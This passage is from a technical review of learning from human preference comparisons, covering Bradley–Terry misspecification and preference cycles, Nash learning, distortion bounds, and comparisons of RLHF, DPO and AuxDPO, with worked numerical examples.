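If a reward exists, each term is a difference in reward, and the differences around a cycle add up to zero. Conversely, if every cycle adds up to zero, the learner can set one answer's score to 0 and find any other score by adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons, since every chain gives the same result. For the three annotators at the start, each term is $\log 2$ and the sum is about 2.1, so they fail the test.

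Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how a data set is made. If, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, a reward always exists and equals $\log(p_+/p_-)$. A developer can arrange this by drawing good answers from one source and bad answers from another. Bradley–Terry is then correct by construction, but the reward only measures how much more likely an answer is to come from the good source. This reward matches what people want only to the extent that the two sources do. If someone instead produces each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are strongly dependent, so Bradley–Terry may be misspecified.

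### What the fit returns when no score exists

When no reward fits the human comparisons, a Bradley–Terry learner still returns a pseudo-true reward, as White's result implies. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the KL divergence this reward minimises is an average over pairs, weighted by how often annotators compared each pair. Suppose a pair makes up a share $w$ of the comparisons, one of its responses, $y$, wins with probability $\omega$, and the learner's reward assigns that outcome probability $q$. The pair then adds $w\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Bern}(\omega)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q))$ to the expected loss, plus a term that does not depend on the reward.

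The ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. In the table above, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B when all three pairs are equally common. If comparisons of A with B make up 80% of the data and the other two pairs 10% each, the scores become 1.54 for A and 1.25 for B. The courier's learned reward also depended on the mix of data, but only because its class lacked a feature, whereas here the mix matters even though the learner can assign any scores.

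Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data. They trained small networks on comparisons that followed a Bradley–Terry model, and others on altered comparisons that no reward could reproduce but that had the same nearest reward. With 131,072 comparisons, both sets of networks came close to that reward. But their predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data, compared with 2.8 on the original.

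### A reversal caused by limited attention

Cycles do not require disagreement between people. Xing considers someone with a single reward who examines some pairs more carefully than others. The model for a pair of answers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R^*_i - R^*_j).$$

Here $R^*$ is the reward the person would assign after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much attention the person gives the pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. An even split of votes can therefore mean either that two answers are about equally good or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

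If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it only rescales the reward. Uneven attention can reverse the ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The attention multipliers are $\varepsilon$ for A and B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A and C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B and C, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The log-odds are therefore

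$$\ell_{AB} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{AC} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{BC} = 5\varepsilon.$$

Every majority favours the better answer, but the cycle adds up to $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, so no reward fits. For probabilities near 50%, the logistic function is almost a straight line and Bradley–Terry fitting is approximately least squares on the log-odds. With equally common pairs and C's score set to 0, the best scores $a$ and $b$ for A and B satisfy

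$$2a - b = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2b - a = 4\varepsilon,$$

which gives $a = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $b = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. The learner ranks B above A, although A is better and wins most of their comparisons.

The reversal also occurs without the approximation. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The exact fit scores A at 0.98 and B at 1.11. The Borda count also ranks B above A, since B wins an average of 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

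In this example, the true reward is in the learner's class, and the error comes entirely from the behavioural model. In the table of two groups, there was no single true reward. The comparisons fail the cycle test in both cases, so a designer cannot use the test to tell which problem is present.

### Reward, attention and habit

A richer behavioural model that included attention and defaults would not solve the problem. Xing proved that comparisons alone cannot separate the two from reward. For any candidate reward $v$ and any attention multipliers, the defaults

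$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

reproduce the data exactly. In the example, the reversed rewards 0, 1 and 2 fit perfectly if the person has a habit of favouring A over both B and C by $2\varepsilon$ and B over C by $10\varepsilon$. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, which could explain any behaviour with any reward, create the same ambiguity. Assuming that there are no defaults helps, but any reward that ranks every compared pair as the majority does can still fit, given suitable attention.

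Passing the cycle test does not rule out defaults either. Suppose people consistently favor confident answers, adding 2 to the score of each. If a careful answer has a true reward of 1 and a confident one has 0, then with an attention multiplier of 1 the learner scores the careful answer 1 and the confident answer 2. Bradley–Terry fits these choices perfectly but ranks the worse answer first.

Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. Suppose a learner knows $\beta$, there are no defaults, and one answer is better than another by $\delta$. To identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error, the learner needs at least $3.24/(\beta\delta)^2$ comparisons. This minimum is 324 when $\beta\delta = 0.1$ and rises to about 1,300 if attention is halved, while no number of comparisons is enough if attention is zero.

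### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

To see whether real votes fail the cycle test, Xing used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The items in this test are models, not individual answers. Xing left out ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

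Any set of log-odds can be split into a part that some set of scores reproduces and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated the votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and only 0.8% of them reached 4.2% ($p = 0.008$).

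The misfit is real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. For scale, a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. The evidence for the misfit is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$).

A misfit of this size can still affect close rankings. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, setting $\varepsilon = 0.08$ gives a loss of about 0.003 bits, and the fit still puts B above A. But people then choose A over B only 52% of the time, so the fit reverses two answers that the voters barely distinguish. Mohri and Zhong (2026) proved a related result in *Mind the Gap* for cases where a correct ranking exists. If every candidate reward function gives two answers nearly the same score, the learner can rank them in the wrong order even when its loss is close to the minimum.

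The test does not show what causes the cycles. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take the most attention, but the data were too sparse to confirm this. The votes also combine many people and many prompts, and aggregation alone can produce cycles, as in the example of the three annotators at the start. The test also does not measure how often people's comparisons of answers to a single prompt form cycles, which matters most for a reward model.

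### A distribution of scores for each answer

One response to hidden context is to learn how much an answer's score varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

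where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it remains even with unlimited data.

They tested both versions on a public Anthropic data set in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the learner was not told which criterion applied. In the mean-and-deviation version, the visible text explained an estimated 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the hidden criterion without any label for it.

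They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
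| List of scores, ranked by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low end of the distribution helps because harmful answers score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gives them a wide spread. This ranking does not recover average utility, because the comparisons do not determine it. It penalises any answer on which judgements differ, so it could also penalise the Pell Grant information. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train policies on them. The mean-and-deviation version also cannot reproduce a cycle of majorities, because it always predicts that the answer with the higher mean wins more often.

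### Learning without a score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work models comparisons in a way that rules out cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this restriction by not using scores. The learner estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce an answer and people choose between them.

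For the three annotators at the start, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. In the table of two groups and in Xing's attention example, it is to give A every time, because a majority prefers A to each rival. Adding or removing C does not change this. But Nash learning still follows the majority when there are only two answers, so it would leave out the Pell Grant information.

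The original method adds a KL penalty and has a unique equilibrium. During training, the policy competes against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. The paper tests the method on text summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simple form of self-play may be unstable. It proposes a stabilised version, proves that it converges, and tests it on large language models.

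Nash learning does not assume that comparisons come from a single reward, but it treats the comparisons as accurate. Xing points out that it can estimate cyclic preferences correctly without identifying the reward behind them. If annotators consistently overlook a subtle error, the equilibrium policy will favour answers that contain it.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared these methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which $\beta$ multiplies the difference in utility. The policy class is unrestricted, so any loss comes from how the method combines different people's comparisons.

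They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. If people choose their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. For example, suppose about 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses the special answer, and the second only slightly prefers the alternatives, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons. All the other answers tie with one another. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the comparison results are the same for all of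 them.

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, $D(\beta)$, with or without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest average utility within the limit. Gölz and colleagues bounded the logistic curve by straight lines, which turns this win rate into a statement about average utility $U$:

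$$0 \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \Big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\,U(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \leq D(\beta)$.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is above $D$ but at most $D^2$ (about 5.5 when $\beta = 4.6$). With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no bound if the pairs to compare can be chosen in any way. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting, where the policy class is unrestricted.

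A small example shows how the KL limit can lead RLHF to choose the worse of two answers. Suppose 96% of users value answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value only $b$, at 1. Almost every comparison in the data involves $c$. With $\beta = 4.6$, $b$ beats $c$ 4.9% of the time and $a$ beats it 4.4% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks $b$ above $a$. This ranking matters when the reference policy almost never gives $c$, because the KL limit can then leave only a choice between $a$ and $b$. RLHF chooses $b$, with an average utility of 0.04, when $a$ would give 0.19. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between the two, which $a$ wins 69% of the time.

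These bounds describe only the worst case. The exponential result also requires that the answers people compare differ greatly from those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Their results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena's, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes comparing language models. The top-ranked language model may be much less useful on average than another on the list, and the ranking can depend on which ones the site pairs.

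### Evidence beyond a single choice

Richer data can remove some of this ambiguity. If each user compared every pair many times, a designer could fit a Bradley–Terry model to each user, recover their utilities up to a constant, and maximise the average directly. Recording the hidden context also helps. For Anthropic's data set, a developer who knew whether each comparison was made on helpfulness or harmlessness could train a separate reward model for each and decide explicitly how to combine them.

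To account for limited attention, Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an existing data set, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The correct answer was known, as was how much closer one bar was than the other. The same difference in closeness affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times might therefore help to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people struggle to see, although this experiment did not test judgments of answer quality.

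## RLHF and DPO when the reward or policy class is too small (2025–2026)

Even when one reward explains people's comparisons perfectly, DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF's objective, but their derivation assumes that the policy class contains the policy that maximises this objective.

### DPO's implicit reward

DPO rests on the formula for the policy that maximises RLHF's objective. Solved for the reward, and up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, the formula gives every policy $\pi$ an implicit reward:

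$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO fits this reward to the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, which projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards of policies the language model can represent. If the policy has a free parameter for every pair of prompt and answer, this set includes every reward, up to a harmless constant per prompt, and DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so its implicit rewards leave out most reward functions. If they leave out the true one, the formula for the best policy gives a policy that the model cannot represent, and DPO and RLHF may arrive at different policies instead.

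### Four combinations of reward and policy class

Shi and colleagues compared RLHF and DPO without assuming that either the reward class or the policy class is adequate. In their main analysis, both methods have unlimited comparisons of answers from the reference policy and optimise perfectly, so any shortfall comes from the limits of those classes. The researchers score each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, which both methods aim to maximise.

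One of their examples has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and $\lambda = 0.1$. The best policy gives A and B about half the time each, for a value of 0.96. A restricted policy class might allow only probabilities proportional to $e^u$, $e^{-u}$ and 1 for A, B and C, with one adjustable number $u$. A policy in this class can make A more likely than C only by making B less likely than C. A reward class has the same defect if it always scores C halfway between A and B.

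| True reward in the reward class? | Best policy in the policy class? | General result | RLHF's value in the example | DPO's value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both find the best policy | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in its class, and DPO can do worse | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy, and RLHF can do worse | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards, otherwise either can win | 0.67 | 0.67 |

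In the second row, DPO's implicit rewards for A, B and C are $0.1u$, $-0.1u$ and 0, apart from a shared constant. People prefer A to C 73% of the time and B to C equally often. Any $u$ that matches one of these rates gets the other badly wrong. The best compromise is $u = 0$, so DPO stays at the reference policy and gives C, the worthless answer, a third of the time. RLHF learns the correct reward and then searches the policy class for the most valuable policy. It chooses $u = 10$ or $u = -10$, which gives A or B almost every time.

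An identity set out by Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains RLHF's advantage here. If $\pi^*$ is the best unrestricted policy and $Z$ is the average of $\exp(R/\lambda)$ under the reference policy, then for a single prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

With the correct reward, RLHF therefore picks the available policy nearest to $\pi^*$ in the divergence that determines a policy's value, while DPO picks the one whose implicit reward best predicts people's comparisons. In the courier example, the weight that best predicted choices likewise differed from the weights that led to the best routes.

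In the third row, the reward model gives all three answers the same score, losing information that the policy could have used. RLHF therefore cannot increase the reward by moving away from the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, and its unrestricted policy can reproduce every comparison.

RLHF achieves its higher value in the second row by giving up variety, almost entirely neglecting one of the two good answers. Dymetman argues that this loss of variety is typical when answers are simply right or wrong, the policy class is too small, and the penalty is weak. In one illustration, Dymetman compares two policies for a task with three correct answers. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the reference policy's proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective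 once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.064.

### When both classes are too small

If the reward class expresses the same rewards as the policy class, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward, however wrong, and end with the same policy. If the classes differ, either method can do better, sometimes by accident. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward class contains only one reward, which wrongly ranks A above B. RLHF still achieves a higher value than DPO (0.73 versus 0.67), because any move away from $u = 0$ makes C less likely. In another example, a richer reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but by less than 0.00001 in value. These examples prove that no general ranking of the two methods exists, but they don't show which is usually better.

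Online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's own answers, can improve on both. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\lambda = 1$, and $u$ must lie between −2 and 2. Ordinary DPO gives A 59% of the time and C 28%, for an average true reward of about 15.8. Comparisons in which B beats C favour a lower $u$ and keep it below 2. As online training makes B rarer, these comparisons also become rarer, and $u$ rises to 2. The policy then gives A 87% of the time, and its average true reward rises to about 21.0.

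New comparisons do not always help DPO. When A and B both have a reward of 12, online DPO stays at the reference policy, even with a sampling rule designed to make its objective resemble RLHF's. RLHF with the correct reward and the same policy class does better.

Shi and colleagues also derived a training objective for reward models that cannot match the true reward everywhere. If the policy class can express every candidate reward, improving the final policy amounts to reducing the squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs of that policy's own answers. Standard fitting instead matches choice probabilities on answers from the reference policy, so it can use a small model's capacity on answers the final policy will rarely give.

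### Why the policy has the harder function to represent

A reward model reads a finished answer and scores it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it must judge at each step how the answer is likely to turn out. Writing $y_{\leq t}$ for the answer up to token $t$, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\big(q^*(x, y_{\leq t})/\lambda\big).$$

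The function $q^*$ equals the true reward at the last token. Before that, it depends on every way in which the reference policy might continue:

$$q^*(x, y_{\leq t}) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(q^*(x, y_{\leq t}, s)/\lambda\big)\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token.

Suppose a correct proof gets a reward of 1 and a faulty one gets 0, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The reference model completes a proof correctly 10% of the time after one opening and 50% of the time after another. A reward model only has to recognise a correct proof, but the best policy must also raise the odds of the second opening over the first by a factor of about 2.6, although neither opening gets any reward by itself. If the reference model became better at completing proofs that start with the first opening, this factor would change even though the reward stayed the same.

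Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. This would help explain why developers can get acceptable results with a reward model much smaller than the policy. RLHF's policy still has to represent a difficult function, but a correct reward model at least lets RLHF find the best policy available.

The same difference can make DPO need more data even when both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues studied two-token answers whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to roughly $k \log d / n$. DPO's target also includes the value of what may follow the first token, which can depend on all $d$ features, so its squared error is at least of order $d/n$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, the reward learner's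 bound is about 11 times smaller, ignoring constants.

That result requires a search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A faster method has an error bound of only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. This bound is no better than $d/n$ when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, which is the range where the proof of DPO's minimum error applies. The theorem therefore shows that the reward can be easier to learn in principle, but not that the practical method is more sample-efficient than DPO.

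### Tests with GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using prompts and comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about the safety of chatbot answers. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, and weakened each class by freezing parts of the network:

| Component | Strong version | Weak version |
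|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The true reward itself | Trained on comparisons, with everything frozen except the last block and the scoring layer |
| Policy | All parameters trainable | First half of the blocks frozen |

RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. When both were strong, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 4, which their analysis of online DPO had predicted.

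These results match the theory but don't isolate the effect of class size. The strong reward model needed no training, while the weak one was trained on a limited set of comparisons, so some of its errors may come from too little data. Online DPO also used the true reward to label the policy's new answers, while RLHF with the weak reward model had no such labels. Each experiment used three random seeds, and GPT-2 Large is small by current standards.

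In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce, which supports the claim about data efficiency.

Shi and colleagues also use the four cases to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether RLHF or DPO is better. Studies with accurate rewards tended to favour RLHF. The original DPO paper found DPO ahead of PPO, but its reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. The explanation is plausible, though none of these studies was designed to vary the size of the reward or policy class.

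### A preference reversed by clean data

In Shi and colleagues' example, DPO at worst fails to improve on the reference policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a case where DPO makes the policy worse.

Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Bradley–Terry comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so we can subtract 1 from each to get 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and an average reward of 1 after the subtraction.

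DPO's implicit rewards are $\lambda\theta$, $-\lambda\theta$ and 0, apart from a shared constant. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO mainly fits the reward difference of 1 between them, so $\lambda\theta \approx 1$ and, with $\lambda = 2$, $\theta \approx 0.5$. The best answer becomes less likely because its probability falls whenever the first answer's rises. The table shows how the result depends on the comparisons.

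| Training | $\theta$ | First answer (reward 1) | Second answer (reward 2) | Third answer (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against third | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.21 | 27% | 41% | 33% | 1.08 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against second | −0.25 | 25% | 42% | 33% | 1.09 |
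| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

The data in this example are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, so neither noise nor missing coverage causes the failure. The imbalance doesn't have to be extreme. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third answers make up more than about 65% of the data.

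RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward below the reference policy's. The reference policy is in the class and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must earn more reward. But Gopalan and colleagues note that this guarantee assumes an accurate reward model. If the reward model could express only rewards of the form $s$, $-s$ and 0, RLHF would learn the same wrong reward as DPO from the same comparisons and make the same mistake.

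### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each answer. Left unrestricted, these numbers could explain every comparison without any change to the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only additions that would not change RLHF's choice of policy. When the KL penalty is strong and the policy stays near the reference, the condition for a single prompt is

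$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = 0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference policy. An addition that meets this condition gives no small change in the parameters any advantage. Together, the implicit rewards and the permitted additions can express any reward, at least approximately, so the true reward is no longer outside the class.

In the three-answer example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0. The condition requires the first two additions to be equal and leaves the third free. With $\lambda = 2$, the true rewards split into two parts:

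$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) + (1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0).$$

The first part is the implicit reward for $\theta = -0.25$, so AuxDPO makes the best answer more likely. This holds for any mix of comparisons that links all three answers. If the data compared only the first and third answers, many combinations of $\theta$ and the additions would fit equally well. The class would no longer be misspecified, but the data could not identify the right policy.

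The proof covers all possible answers, which far outnumber the model's parameters. The practical version has only two additions per comparison, so it usually has far fewer additions than a fully trained model has parameters. Enforcing the condition exactly would then usually force every addition to zero. The implementation instead applies a soft penalty to one batch at a time and keeps the additions from shrinking to zero, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

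Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP, on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The model scored 25.4% before training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference data (UltraFeedback) | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
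| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did best on most tests of whether a model gave the better of two answers a higher score. One exception was the test of Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on general data, in which IPO improved accuracy by 14.6% and AuxDPO by 12.5%.

Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each model could change during training. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the last block, or a small add-on to it, was trainable, as expected if AuxDPO corrects for a small policy class. But its advantage often remained when all the parameters could change, so the extra variables may help in other ways too. The main comparisons did not include two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy that RLHF would have found.

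### Assuming a reward class instead of a demonstrator class

A similar choice arises when a model learns from correct answers instead of comparisons. The usual method, maximum likelihood, imitates the demonstrator and works well if the demonstrator's policy is in a small known class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* assumes only that a small known class contains the true reward, which in the simplest case marks each answer as right or wrong. This assumption is strictly weaker when demonstrations are always correct, because many policies for choosing among correct answers are compatible with the same reward. The learner does not need to know which one the demonstrator uses.

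Maximum likelihood can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose a question has 101 correct answers, and the demonstrator always gives the same one. The learner considers the true marking rule and a rival rule that accepts the demonstrated answer and 99 wrong ones. It represents each rule by a policy that picks evenly among the accepted answers, so the policy class excludes the demonstrator even though the reward class contains the true rule. The rival's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101. With enough demonstrations, maximum likelihood selects the rival with near certainty, and the resulting policy answers correctly only 1% of the time.

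In the paper's alternative, the learner gives every candidate reward a weight and chooses the answer whose accepting candidates have the most total weight. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it discards the candidates that reject that answer. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer. The total weight never rises, because the candidates that accept the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those that accept the demonstrator's. The true reward's weight doubles with every mistake, so the learner can make at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the limit is 19 mistakes. In the example above, the learner gives the demonstrated answer from the start, since it is the only one that both rules accept.

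The method learns to answer well without identifying the true reward. An extended version handles graded rewards and imperfect demonstrators. A direct implementation has to update every candidate separately, which is impossible for a class as large as all the settings of a neural network. The guarantee still requires the true reward to be in the class. If every candidate rejects at least one correct demonstration, the simple version discards all the candidates.
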